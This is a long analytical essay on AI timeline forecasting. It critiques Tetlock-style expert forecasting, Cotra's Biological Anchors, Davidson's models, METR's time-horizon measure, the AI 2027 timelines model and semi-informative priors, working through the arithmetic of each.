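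Tetlock's results may not apply to AI, because his questions concerned politics and economics, where few measures improve as steadily as computing power has. A hedgehog whose one idea was that more computation produces better AI would have forecast many benchmarks well over the past decade, but could still have been badly wrong about radiologists. His results also don't show that political events are unpredictable. *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014) reports that Tetlock's later Good Judgment Project won a contest run by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services. The project's best method of combining forecasts was on the right side of 50% for 86.2% of daily forecasts.

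That success came on questions that typically resolved within months. Rosenberg and colleagues cite a later study by Tetlock in which experts beat a simple extrapolation of base rates on some kinds of question over 25 years, although they were much less accurate than they were over two years or less. Neither set of results is much evidence of how well people can forecast events as far away as 2100.

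### Jobs, funding and friends

Forecasters' jobs can give them a reason to be biased, but having a reason doesn't show that they are biased. People often say that company researchers predict rapid progress because they own shares, that academics doubt it because the companies have overtaken them, and that safety organisations predict disaster because it brings in donations. Any of these explanations could be true of particular people. Sceptics who sell books and lectures also have a reason to be biased.

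The measured differences between kinds of expert are smaller than this account implies. Murphy and colleagues found no systematic difference in LEAP between computer scientists, economists, people in industry and people in policy, and the gaps they did find were small and rarely statistically significant. The obvious exception is the heads of AI companies, who have predicted human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029, much earlier than most of the panel. This comparison isn't quite fair, because the panel answered defined questions in private while the company heads were speaking in public. It also doesn't show whether the company heads believe their dates, give them to attract investors, or know something that outsiders don't.

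Self-selection may explain the 18-year gap between AGI researchers and other AI researchers in the public predictions. If people who already expect AGI soon are more likely to work on it, the two groups can differ widely even if the work changes no one's mind. Suppose 200 of 1,000 researchers expect AGI soon, and half of them go to work on it, compared with one in twenty of the other 800. The AGI field then has 100 researchers who expect AGI soon and 40 who don't, so 71% expect it soon, compared with 12% of the remaining 860 researchers.

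Selection also affected the persuasion tournament. About 42% of its experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The effective altruism movement has long treated AI as a serious threat to humanity, so part of the difference between the two groups may reflect community ties rather than expertise. The figures don't show whether attending meetups made people worried about AI or whether people who were already worried were more likely to attend.

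The adversarial collaboration gives more direct evidence of peer influence. For the median sceptic, the most informative question was whether superforecasters would change their minds by 2030. For the concerned group, the most informative question that resolves by 2030 was whether respected alignment researchers would change theirs. Rosenberg and colleagues think the most likely reason is that people expect peers they trust to change their minds only if important evidence appears. That would be reasonable, though participants may also simply follow their group. If each group mainly trusts its own members, evidence that persuades one group may take a long time to reach the other.

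Some suspect that funding influenced the forecasts, but nobody has measured whether it did. Open Philanthropy, which has spent heavily on reducing risks from AI, paid for the adversarial collaboration and helped fund LEAP. Its staff also recommended many of the concerned participants, so the funder had some influence over who represented that side. But the collaboration reported that eight weeks of argument had barely changed the sceptics' views, which is unlikely to be the result an organisation worried about AI wanted.

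Personality is another possible explanation, but nobody has tested it properly. The organisers noticed that sceptics spent longer on each question and met more deadlines, and some early readers guessed that the concerned participants were more open to unusual ideas. But each side had only eleven people, and most of the sceptics were superforecasters who were used to such work, so these differences could easily reflect how the organisers recruited participants.

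A comparison between people in different jobs always mixes the effect of the job with their reasons for taking it. Following the same people as they change employers would be more informative, because it would show whether their forecasts shift before or after the job change. LEAP surveys its members every month, so it could eventually do this if enough of them change jobs.

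## What went wrong in the models that calculate a date?

Some forecasters try to get past conflicting intuitions by calculating a date. They choose something measurable, estimate how much of it advanced AI would need, and work out when developers will have that much. Anyone who disagrees can identify the number they reject, change it and rerun the model.

Ajeya Cotra's *Biological Anchors* (2020) calculated a date from computing power, and the timelines model behind *AI 2027* used the length of the tasks that AI can complete. We can't score their final dates yet, but we can compare many of their inputs with what happened.

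### From the brain to a date

Cotra wanted to know when developers could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI that affects the world at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* explains that computation looked to her like the main constraint because many ideas behind deep learning were decades old and became competitive only when researchers had enough computing power. Computation is also easy to count in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic.

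The hard part was estimating how much computation the training would take with 2020 methods. Cotra treated the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible and asked how much computation had gone into "training" it. She used six possible answers and gave each a weight.

| Anchor | What it counts | Median requirement (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A human brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
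| Neural network, short horizon | Training a brain-sized network with quick feedback | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | Training a network with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The same brain-sized network with slower feedback | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | The same network with very slow feedback | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | All computation by nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
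| None of these | More than the anchors suggest | not stated | 10% |

For the neural-network anchors, the calculation is roughly:

training computation = F × D × H

F is the computation the network does while processing as much data as a person takes in during one second. D is the number of training examples, which rises with the size of the network. H is the horizon length, or how many seconds of experience it takes to tell whether a change to the network made it better or worse. One sentence is enough if the task is to answer true-or-false questions about a sentence, but it might take months if the task is to run a company. Cotra allowed H to range from one second to a billion seconds (about 32 years) and called it her largest source of uncertainty.

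If we add up the weights from the top of the table, the total passes 50% at the medium-horizon anchor. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* gives the overall median as 10³⁵ FLOP.

Cotra then projected how much computation a developer could afford in each year from 2025 to 2100. She assumed that:

- spending on the largest training run would double every two years, up to 1% of the GDP of the richest country;
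- the price of computation would halve about every two and a half years, until it had fallen a millionfold;
- better algorithms would halve the computation needed for a given result every two to three years, up to a limit that depended on the anchor.

Multiplying the money spent by the computation each dollar buys gives physical compute, and multiplying that by the gain from better algorithms gives effective compute. Transformative AI becomes affordable in the first year t in which:

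effective compute available in year t ≥ training computation required with 2020 methods

The model uses a range of values for the requirement, so it produces a range of dates. It put the probability of transformative AI at about 8% before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100, and Cotra rounded the median to 2050.

### How much one growth rate matters

A simplified version of the model shows how sensitive the date is to one input. OpenAI trained GPT-3 in 2020 with about 10²³ FLOP, which is 12 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) below 10³⁵. If physical compute grows by a factor of p each year and algorithmic efficiency by a factor of a, the time needed to close the gap is:

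years = 12 / (log₁₀ p + log₁₀ a)

| Growth in physical compute per year | Growth in efficiency per year | Years to close the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9 times | 1.3 times | 31 |
| 3.6 times | 1.3 times | 18 |
| 1.9 times | 3 times | 16 |
| 3.6 times | 3 times | 12 |

This is only an illustration, because it leaves out Cotra's limits on growth, her expectation of a rapid rise in spending before 2025, and the spread in the requirement. The growth rates in the top row are close to those she assumed for the years after 2025, and the bottom row uses later measurements. Counted from 2020, the top row gives 2051 and the bottom row 2032.

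The later measurements come from *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Scott Alexander's 2026 review of the model on Astral Codex Ten. He used figures that John Crox had taken from Epoch AI's data. Alexander thinks Cotra came close on spending and the price of computation. She did not account for training runs getting longer. Her largest error was expecting efficiency to improve by about 30% a year, when the measured rate was about 200%.

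His verdict on spending seems generous for the years after 2025. Spending that doubles every two years grows 1.4 times a year, while Crox estimates that it has recently grown about 2.5 times a year. The table also shows why it is hard to attribute the whole error to one input. Correcting the efficiency rate moves the calculated date 15 years earlier if physical compute grows 1.9 times a year, but only six years earlier if it grows 3.6 times a year.

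Cotra's efficiency figure came mainly from a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI. They found that by 2019 researchers could match AlexNet's 2012 performance with 44 times less computation, so the requirement had halved every 16 months. Cotra used a slower rate because researchers can work directly on a narrow task with a clear score, which nobody can yet do with transformative AI.

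This argument was sensible but pushed the estimate in the wrong direction. According to Alexander, later research found that measured algorithmic progress varies about tenfold with the difficulty of the task. Matching AlexNet had become easy, so researchers had already made most of the available gains, while the most advanced systems still had much more room to improve. Without Cotra's adjustment, the 16-month figure means growth of about 1.7 times a year. With physical compute growing 3.6 times a year, that would close the gap in about 15 years, so the adjustment explains less than half of the six-year difference.

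The newer efficiency figure is also uncertain. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months, with a 95% range of five to 14 months. In the simplified model, that range gives about nine to 15 years.

### The audit that moved 2040 to 2030

Crox's own calculations, in *Takeoff speeds update*, concern a later model. In 2023 Tom Davidson, also of Open Philanthropy, extended Cotra's approach to include feedback, in which AI that can do part of AI research speeds up the rest. His central estimate for when AI could automate the whole economy was about 2040. Crox found that effective compute was growing about 12-fold a year, compared with about 2.5-fold in Davidson's original model.

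Correcting this moved the date from 2040 to late 2034. Crox's other change had a larger effect. He estimated that AI systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research, and used this to recalculate how much more computation full automation would need. The requirement fell from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² FLOP. This change alone moved the date to 2032, and both changes together moved it to late 2028. The average date over several scenarios was 2030.

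The 2.5% was a guess, but it moved the date by eight years, compared with about five for the growth rate, which Epoch AI had measured. Crox says the guess is hard to ground in evidence and considers values from 1% to 10%. His aggressive scenario, which uses 10% and faster trends, put full automation in 2026, which was plainly too early.

### What Cotra had warned about

Cotra stated many of these weaknesses herself. When she announced the report in *Draft report on AI timelines*, she said its numbers were "very much in flux" and asked people not to share its main graphs widely without the context. She wrote that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model, and that many readers would want to change her assumptions about it.

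She was less successful at predicting the direction of her errors. According to Epoch AI's summary, she thought the model gave too much probability to early dates because it ignored obstacles such as regulation, and too little to late dates because researchers would by then have found other routes to transformative AI. The growth data now suggest that the model gave too little probability to early dates.

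In 2022 Cotra moved her median to 2040. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten quotes her explanation that the change came mostly from more thought and conversation, not from events. The commenter suspects that social pressure had shaped the original date, and that if she had used a higher efficiency figure in 2020, she would have adjusted other inputs to keep the date respectable. Alexander replies that Cotra had little freedom to choose that figure, because she had only one suitable study. The commenter answers that about five changes in her 2022 revision shortened the timeline, and none of them simply raised the efficiency rate.

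In 2020, Cotra could have reached an earlier date with reasonable assumptions, though this doesn't tell us why she chose the assumptions she did. Her case shows that a long calculation can leave its author free to move the date by roughly a decade, even when every step is public.

Alexander says that a date in the 2050s "no longer seems plausible". Many forecasters would agree, but transformative AI hasn't arrived, so this judgment only compares one forecast with others. Cotra's distribution also allowed for early dates. If transformative AI arrives in 2029, an event she gave about an 8% chance will have happened, which would count heavily against her model but not refute it.

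### Whether the anchors support anything

Better growth rates don't show that the estimate of how much computation AI requires is right. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* covers an earlier dispute on this point between Cotra and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky argued in 2021 that the brain's computation is almost useless for predicting when AI will arrive, because AI will use computation so differently. He also pointed to past failures of the method. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated the brain's computing power and expected a supercomputer to match it by 2010. Supercomputers had passed his figure by then, but nobody knew how to make them think.

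*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors*, a reply to the 2026 review, objects to averaging the anchors. Multiplying several rough guesses can give a useful estimate of an unfamiliar quantity, but only if every guess has some connection to the truth. In that case, if five guesses are each wrong by a factor of two, in random directions, the errors partly cancel and the answer is typically wrong by a factor of less than five. The essay's main example of a guess without that connection is the evolution anchor, where nematodes (tiny worms) account for more than 90% of the computation. It is hard to see how the number of nematodes could affect the difficulty of building AI.

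Alexander's defence is that the extreme anchors cancel out. His arithmetic is correct. If we remove the lifetime and evolution anchors from the table, the median still falls at the medium-horizon anchor. However, this shows only that the extreme anchors have little effect on the median. The medium-horizon anchor still needs its own justification, and it depends on H, the quantity Cotra was least sure about.

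How the anchors are combined also matters. In *Roodman's Thoughts on Biological Anchors*, David Roodman, an economist who reviewed a draft in April 2020, mainly criticized the report's "ecumenical" approach. Suppose one anchor puts the requirement at 10³² FLOP and another at 10³⁷, each with a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude.

- If they are rival theories and only one is right, we should average them as Cotra did. The result centres on 10³⁴·⁵, with a standard deviation of 3.2 orders of magnitude.
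- If they are independent measurements of the same thing, Bayes' rule gives the same centre but a standard deviation of only 1.4.

The anchors look much more like rival theories than measurements, so the wider spread is the better choice. But averaging rival theories helps only if at least one of them is right or close to right.

The reader David Schneider-Joseph found another problem, which Alexander shared in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*. Cotra estimated that 2020 methods were about 2.5 orders of magnitude less efficient than brains, give or take one. She drew on comparisons such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Most of these comparisons have nothing to do with 2020 algorithms, so they would have given much the same estimate in 2000 or 2040.

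This is a serious flaw in a model that measures progress from 2020. Suppose someone had made the same comparisons in 2000 and reached the same requirement. If algorithms then became three times as efficient every year, the requirement should have fallen by a factor of 3²⁰, or more than nine orders of magnitude, by 2020. Yet the comparisons would still give the original figure. If efficiency grew by a factor of only 1.3 a year, the discrepancy would be just over two orders of magnitude, so correcting Cotra's growth rate makes the problem worse.

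A commenter on Cotra's announcement defends the framework by comparing it to a climate model. Someone who thinks AI will require less computation, or that data matters more than computation, can put that view into the model and still use the rest. This flexibility is useful, but the model can't settle the most disputed question because users supply the answer. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* notes that Daniel Kokotajlo, who praised the model, replaced the anchors with his own estimate of the requirement. *AI 2027*, the scenario he later wrote with colleagues, based its dates largely on a different measure.

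### What METR's time horizon measures

METR introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (March 2025). Its researchers timed skilled people on tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, then gave the same tasks to AI systems. For each system, they fitted a curve that relates its chance of success to the time t that the task takes a person:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)ᵇ)

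The time horizon h is the task length at which the chance of success is 50%, and b determines how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then one of the best systems, had a 50% horizon of about an hour and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes, which makes b roughly 1. By this formula, it should have completed about a third of two-hour tasks and a fifth of four-hour ones.

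People often misread the horizon. Kwa, one of the paper's main authors, lists common mistakes in *Thomas Kwa's Shortform*. The horizon is the amount of sequential human work that an AI can replace half the time. It isn't how long an AI can work by itself, since AI systems usually finish much faster than people do. In the comments on his review, Alexander describes the horizon as the point where AI is at "parity" with humans, which is too strong because the system still fails half the tasks at that length.

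Kwa also notes that horizons grew about sixfold in the nine months after the paper. That is a doubling about every three and a half months, compared with every seven months in the paper's long-run trend. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) shows how much the rate depends on where the trend starts. The last column below starts from Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025 with a measured horizon of 320 minutes, and extends each rate until the horizon reaches 2,000 hours, about one working year.

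| Trend fitted to models since | Doubling time | Horizon reaches a working year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | mid-2030 |
| 2023 | 131 days | December 2028 |
| 2024 | 89 days | December 2027 |

All three rates come from the same measurements. Forecasters who think reasoning models permanently increased the pace will calculate the rate from 2024 onward, while those who think the boost was temporary will prefer a longer record. Determining which view is right will take more data, which METR can't supply because it can no longer measure the best systems well enough.

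METR's suite has too few long tasks. To find the length at which a system succeeds half the time, METR needs plenty of tasks that the system fails, and the best systems now complete most of the suite. The January update raised the number of tasks that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. Suppose all 31 took 16 hours. With b equal to 1, a system that completed 16 of them would have a horizon of about 17 hours. Three more successes by luck would raise that estimate by nearly half, to about 25 hours.

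METR's published ranges show the same problem. Kwa puts the usual uncertainty at a factor of about two in each direction and says it is wider for recent models. METR's first measurement of Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026, had a 95% range of six to 98 hours. In March METR corrected its statistical method, which lowered recent estimates by up to 20%. In May it said measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. New long tasks are expensive because METR has to pay skilled people to spend days on each one.

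### How *AI 2027* turned a trend into a date

Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic published the timelines model behind *AI 2027* in April 2025 with the forecasting company FutureSearch. It estimated when AI would reach a milestone called the superhuman coder, an AI that can do all the programming in AI research at the level of a leading company's best engineer, but much faster and more cheaply. One of the model's two methods extended METR's trend. The modellers started from the 80% horizon at the time, about 15 minutes, and estimated what horizon a superhuman coder would need. They then chose a doubling time and a shape for the curve, and added an allowance for AI speeding up AI research. Thousands of runs with different values produced a spread of dates.

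The other method started from the date when AI would master RE-Bench. It then added estimates of how long developers would need to close the gaps between the benchmark's engineering problems and real work.

In June 2025 a physicist who writes under the name titotal published *A Deep Critique of AI 2027's Bad Timeline Models*. He objected most strongly to the shape of the curve. In many of the runs, each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, which the modellers called superexponential growth. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the next takes 4.05, and so on, and n doublings take:

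4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1 months

This total never exceeds 45 months, however large n becomes, so the horizon on this curve becomes infinite less than four years after the start. The starting horizon therefore hardly matters. We can see this by supposing that a superhuman coder needs an 80% horizon of ten working years, or 20,000 hours.

| Starting horizon | Years needed if doublings always take 4.5 months | Years needed if each doubling takes 10% less time |
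|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 6.1 | 3.1 |
| 15 milliseconds | 12.1 | 3.6 |

With the accelerating curve, AI systems that could do only tasks that take a human 15 milliseconds would be about six months behind the real ones. titotal made the same point by putting an absurdly short horizon into the model and getting a similar date. He concluded that much of the result came from the curve's shape rather than from METR's data.

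He also argued that the curve fitted the past badly. We can check this roughly by running the accelerating curve backwards from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon of one hour. It takes nearly eight years to fall to about two seconds, the horizon METR gave GPT-2, but GPT-2 was released in 2019, only six years before Claude 3.7 Sonnet. titotal also criticised parameters that rested on little evidence, and a graph the team had shared that didn't match the model's curves.

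Lifland accepted some of these points, including the one about the graph, and corrected the mistakes. He defended accelerating growth on theoretical grounds. An AI that matched people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, and doubling at a constant rate never reaches infinity. He also thought each doubling might need fewer new skills than the last. A person has more to learn to get from two-day projects to four-day ones than from one-year projects to two-year ones.

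This argument is a reason to expect the curve to bend upwards at some point, but not a reason to choose 10% or to start the bend in 2025. The next year's results didn't settle the matter. From a one-hour horizon in February 2025, doubling every 4.5 months would give about six hours by February 2026, and the accelerating curve would give nearly eight. METR's corrected estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released that month, was about 12 hours. Both curves were too low, and METR's error bars are far too wide to distinguish six hours from eight.

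### A new model and a graded scenario

The AI Futures Model of December 2025 replaced this one. It links the horizon to effective compute rather than to the calendar, and projects effective compute from the growth of computing power and research effort. The horizon therefore grows more slowly if investment slows. AI that can do part of the coding speeds up software research, which adds to effective compute. An automated coder arrives in the model when the horizon reaches the required length, and later stages cover AI that also chooses which experiments to run. The shape of the curve is still open to dispute, because the group had to decide whether each doubling of the horizon needs less effective compute than the last.

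Three months later the group changed several inputs in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026). Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the present doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5, citing METR's revised trend and the results of new models. The update defines an automated coder as AI so useful that a company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using it for coding. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% horizon he thought an automated coder would need, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Together with some smaller changes, this made his median more than a year earlier, moving it to mid-2028.

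METR's data can test the new doubling time, but nobody has measured how long a horizon an automated coder needs. Suppose the 80% horizon is now one hour and doubles every four months. Reaching three working years takes about 12.5 doublings, or 50 months, while reaching one working year takes 11 doublings, or 44 months. In this simple version, Kokotajlo's impression of a single model moved the date about six months earlier. He may be right, since experience of using a system is evidence, but a different forecaster could have used the same system and left the figure at three years.

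The group has also compared *AI 2027* with events. In the scenario, for example, AI scores 85% on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but OpenAI reported 74.9% for GPT-5 that August. Kokotajlo and colleagues estimate that events overall have moved at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace, and say that an automated coder would arrive in 2028 if this continued. In *AI 2027*, AI takes over coding in March 2027, 23 months after the scenario was published in April 2025. At 65% of the pace, those 23 months become about 35, which moves the date to March 2028.

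Few forecasting groups grade themselves this openly, and 65% is a respectable result for a scenario that many readers considered absurd. But extending that pace to 2028 assumes that the scenario has the right events in the right order. Its later stages depend on AI greatly accelerating AI research, which the events of 2025 hardly tested.

### What a sensitivity analysis can't find

Modellers normally check a result with a sensitivity analysis, in which they change the inputs and see how far the date moves. This works well when an input is wrong. Anyone who had raised the efficiency rate in Cotra's model to three times a year would have seen the date move many years earlier and known to research that number more carefully.

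Changing a model's inputs can't reveal an error in its form. If a modeller includes only constant doublings, no choice of starting horizon or doubling time will make the doublings speed up. Cotra's model similarly counts the computation used in training. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* argues that reasoning models undermine this approach, because they improve by using more computation on each question. It cites an estimate that GPT-5 took about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, only two and a half times as much as GPT-4, whereas earlier generations had each used about a hundred times as much as the one before. A commenter replies that computation used to answer questions soon costs more than hiring people, so training still matters most in the long run. Even if the commenter is right, nobody would have discovered this issue by changing the inputs to Cotra's model. Modellers can find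 this kind of error by testing a model against past data, as titotal did, or by comparing it with a model built differently.

The link between the measure and the target can also be wrong. METR examined this in August 2025 with 18 tasks from open-source software projects. An AI agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote code that passed the projects' automatic tests on 38% of the tasks. METR's staff reviewed a sample of the passing code and found none of it ready to use, because of problems such as missing documentation and poor test coverage. The time horizon relies mostly on automatic scoring, so a forecasting model could predict it perfectly and still give too early a date for automating programming. Varying the required horizon covers some of this risk, but only if AI's ability to do the job improves along with its ability to pass tests.

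Sarma and colleagues recommend that independent institutions test the influential models by challenging their core assumptions, publishing sensitivity analyses and comparing predictions with outcomes. The last of these is the most useful for time-horizon models, provided that the outcomes include accepted work as well as test scores. METR's study had a tiny sample and used an AI system that is now old. Repeating it with each new generation of systems would show whether the gap between passing tests and producing usable code is closing. Forecasters need to know this before they can turn a longer horizon into a date.

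## How can a forecast allow for an approach nobody has invented?

Cotra's model and the time-horizon models project the progress of methods that developers already use. If AGI requires a different method, nobody can measure that method's progress yet. A forecaster can still estimate how likely it is that developers will need a new method, and how long they might take to find it and make it work.

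### The dispute over present methods

Some forecasters expect steady improvements to today's methods to lead to AGI. As Sarma and colleagues summarise the argument, language models have improved predictably over several orders of magnitude of scaling, and there is no principled reason for this to stop at a particular size. The models have also become competent in fields as different as coding and medicine, which suggests that they are learning something general. If developers run short of human writing, they can train models on synthetic data, meaning text that other models produce. Dario Amodei holds this view, and expects AI that is good at coding and research to help build its successors.

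LeCun thinks AGI needs a different architecture, or basic network design. Fortune (2025) reports his view that developers won't reach human-level AI just by making large language models bigger. He argues that these models lack sensory experience, an internal model of the world and the ability to plan. His alternative, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture, learns a simplified description of what it observes and predicts how that description will change, rather than predicting the next word of a text.

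A stronger version of this position is that present systems can't invent the method that would replace them. According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), one possible reason is that a model trained on human concepts might be unable to form new ones from raw data. If so, AI would be of little help with the hardest part of the search. There isn't much direct evidence either way. Dubach, in *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand*, reports that Google's AlphaEvolve system found a way to speed up part of the company's Gemini model by 23%, which cut training time by 1%. This is useful engineering but far from a new architecture. The mathematical results of 2026 are better evidence that AI can contribute new ideas, though a computer can check a proof with little computation, while testing an architecture may take an expensive training run.

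Others think the question is open. *From AGI to ASI* treats scaling and new paradigms as two possible routes beyond AGI. It warns that nobody can easily predict what a new paradigm would be or how much energy, computation and data it would need, so forecasts beyond such a shift are "quite vacuous".

People who reject current methods may still expect human-level AI soon. In October 2024 LeCun said it would take "several years if not a decade", though he added that it could take much longer. A decade from then is 2034, earlier than the median date for HLMI in any of the AI Impacts surveys.

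### What the AAAI survey asked

The best-known poll on this question was for a report on the future of AI research by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society. In it, 76% of respondents thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" to yield AGI was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to succeed (AAAI, 2025). According to The Decoder, 475 people took part, 67% of them working in academia and 53% in North America.

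The question's wording doesn't show that a majority takes LeCun's side, though news reports often treat the result that way. Someone who expects AGI to come from language models after a dozen modest improvements could fairly say that scaling alone is unlikely to succeed. The question also covers all current approaches, not just language models, and gives no date. Academics are probably more sceptical than researchers at AI companies.

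A respondent can also call an outcome "unlikely" and still give it a substantial probability. Suppose the 76% gave scaling a 20% chance on average and everyone else gave it 80%. The average over all respondents would be 0.76 × 20% + 0.24 × 80%, or about 34%. A forecaster who ignored present methods because of the survey would be going much further than the respondents did.

The survey also predates the Olympiad gold medals of July 2025 and the mathematical results of 2026, and some respondents have probably changed their minds since.

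A 2026 survey of foreign-policy experts by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, bears indirectly on the dispute. About 46% expected that only a few actors would be able to develop the most advanced AI in 2035, while 54% expected that dozens of states and other groups would. In *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, Brandt and Segal think the first group probably expects scaling to remain necessary and expensive, and the second expects breakthroughs that make AI cheaper. That is plausible, but the experts might also have been thinking of theft, export controls or cheaper chips.

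### Combining two forecasts

A forecaster who isn't sure whether present methods suffice can make one forecast for each case and combine them. Let w be the probability that they suffice:

P(AGI by 2035) = w × P(AGI by 2035 | they suffice) + (1 − w) × P(AGI by 2035 | they don't)

This is called a mixture. In the table, the first two rows are invented forecasts for the two cases, and the others combine them.

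| | By 2030 | By 2035 | By 2045 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| If present methods suffice | 35% | 70% | 95% | 99% |
| If they don't | 3% | 10% | 30% | 70% |
| Combined, with w = 0.6 | 22% | 46% | 69% | 87% |
| Combined, with w = 0.3 | 13% | 28% | 50% | 79% |

Lowering w from 0.6 to 0.3 reduces the chance of AGI by 2035 from 46% to 28% and moves the median from about 2037 to about 2045. A forecaster who can't choose between the two weights can use their average, 0.45, which gives 37% by 2035.

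The forecaster must say what counts as a present method, or w has no clear meaning. In early 2024, someone could have called reasoning models either a new approach or an improvement to an old one. A present method might workably be defined as any system built around a transformer (the architecture behind today's language models) that first learns to predict text.

People argue mostly about w, but the forecast for the second case matters just as much. If the chance of AGI by 2035 without present methods were 40% instead of 10%, the combined figures would be 58% and 49%, so the dispute over w would make little difference.

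Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* that the chance of a new paradigm arriving soon is higher than people assume. He uses Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that gives something that has lasted T years a T / (T + t) chance of lasting another t years. The transformer appeared in 2017, so by 2026 nine years had passed without an equally important advance. The rule gives a 25% chance of one within three years and a 50% chance within nine. Alexander dates modern deep learning to 2010, and the same reasoning gives a 25% chance of an advance on that scale within about five years.

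Even a large enough advance might not lead to AGI, and developers would need time to build it into a product. Suppose development takes two years and half of such advances lead to AGI. The chance of AGI by the end of 2035 through a transformer-sized advance is then 7/16 × 1/2, or about 22%. For an advance as big as deep learning, it is 7/23 × 1/2, or about 15%. These figures are rough, but they suggest the 10% in the table may be too low.

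The rule's weak point is the list of past advances, because the answer depends largely on how large an advance the forecaster thinks AGI needs. Alexander also lists chatbots trained on human feedback (2022) and reasoning at length before answering (2024). If AGI needs only something on that scale, the wait is measured from 2024, and the rule gives an even chance of the next advance by 2028. But his list has nothing between 1967 and 2010, so someone who counted only the largest advances could justify a wait of decades.

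### A forecast that ignores how good AI is

Another method estimates the probability of AGI without judging present systems. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began. Each year this person learned only how much work had gone into the field and that AGI did not yet exist. Davidson asked what probability they should give to AGI in the next few years.

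In the simplest version, each year of research is a trial with some unknown, constant chance of success. If the chance in the first year was 1/m and n years have failed, the chance in the next year is 1/(m + n). To find the chance that the next k years also fail, we multiply the chances of failure for each year:

(m + n − 1)/(m + n) × (m + n)/(m + n + 1) × … × (m + n + k − 2)/(m + n + k − 1)

Each denominator cancels the next numerator, which leaves:

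chance of success within k years = 1 − (m + n − 1) / (m + n + k − 1)

By the end of 2026, 70 years had passed without AGI. If m is 300, the chance of AGI by the end of 2040 (k = 14) is 1 − 369/383, or 3.7%. If m is 100, the chance is 7.7%.

The choice of m matters a lot. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for someone who knows nothing, amounts to m = 2. It would have given AGI a 91% chance in the first ten years, which is far too high for an ambitious research project. Davidson therefore looked at comparable cases, including 11 major successes in science and technology that took a median of 75 years. Because this list leaves out failures, he drew a more cautious estimate from it, a 25% chance of AGI within the first century, which corresponds to m = 300. Famous mathematical conjectures have about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in a given year. He called all these arguments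 "fairly weak" and favoured values of m from 100 to 1,000.

With m at 300, 70 years without AGI lower the yearly chance only from 0.33% to 0.27%. The argument that AGI must be far off because researchers have already tried for so long is therefore weak. A very low forecast must come mainly from an initial belief that AGI would take centuries.

Calendar years are a crude measure, because far more people work on AI now than in 1960. Davidson also tried defining a trial as a 1% increase in the total years of work by AI researchers, or as a 1% increase in the largest amount of computation used to develop a system. The table shows his 2021 estimates of the probability of AGI by 2036.

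| What counts as a trial | Low | Central | High | High, counting from 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| 1% more researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| 1% more computation | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

The last column starts in 2000, roughly when computing power comparable to the brain's became affordable, so it excludes most of the years of failure. The lower rows give higher figures because these inputs have grown quickly. American research in general grew by about 4.3% a year, while the number of AI papers grew by about 11%. At the higher rate, researchers complete about 2.5 times as many trials each year as they would at the lower one.

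For his overall forecast, Davidson gave each way of counting a weight of 30% and gave the remaining 10% to AGI being impossible. He then reduced the weight of versions that had expected AGI by 2020. This gave a probability of AGI of 8% by 2036, with a range from 1% to 18%, and 20% by 2100.

At least one input is already out of date. His central figure of 15% for the computation estimate is the average of 11%, if the largest training run by 2036 costs $100 million, and 20%, if it costs $100 billion. Sam Altman said in 2023 that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million, so the central figure should now be nearer to 20%.

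The main objection is that this method ignores most of what we know. In the comments on *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, an explanation of the framework that Epoch AI published, one reader writes that a "first trial" has no clear meaning and that the prior "is useless". Davidson argues that nobody has to believe research literally consists of trials, because the formula spreads probability over how much effort AGI might take. But he agrees that the method ignores how close we are to AGI, which some people consider the most important evidence. In 2021 he thought this omission made his near-term figures too high, because the best systems were so far from AGI, but it probably makes them too low today.

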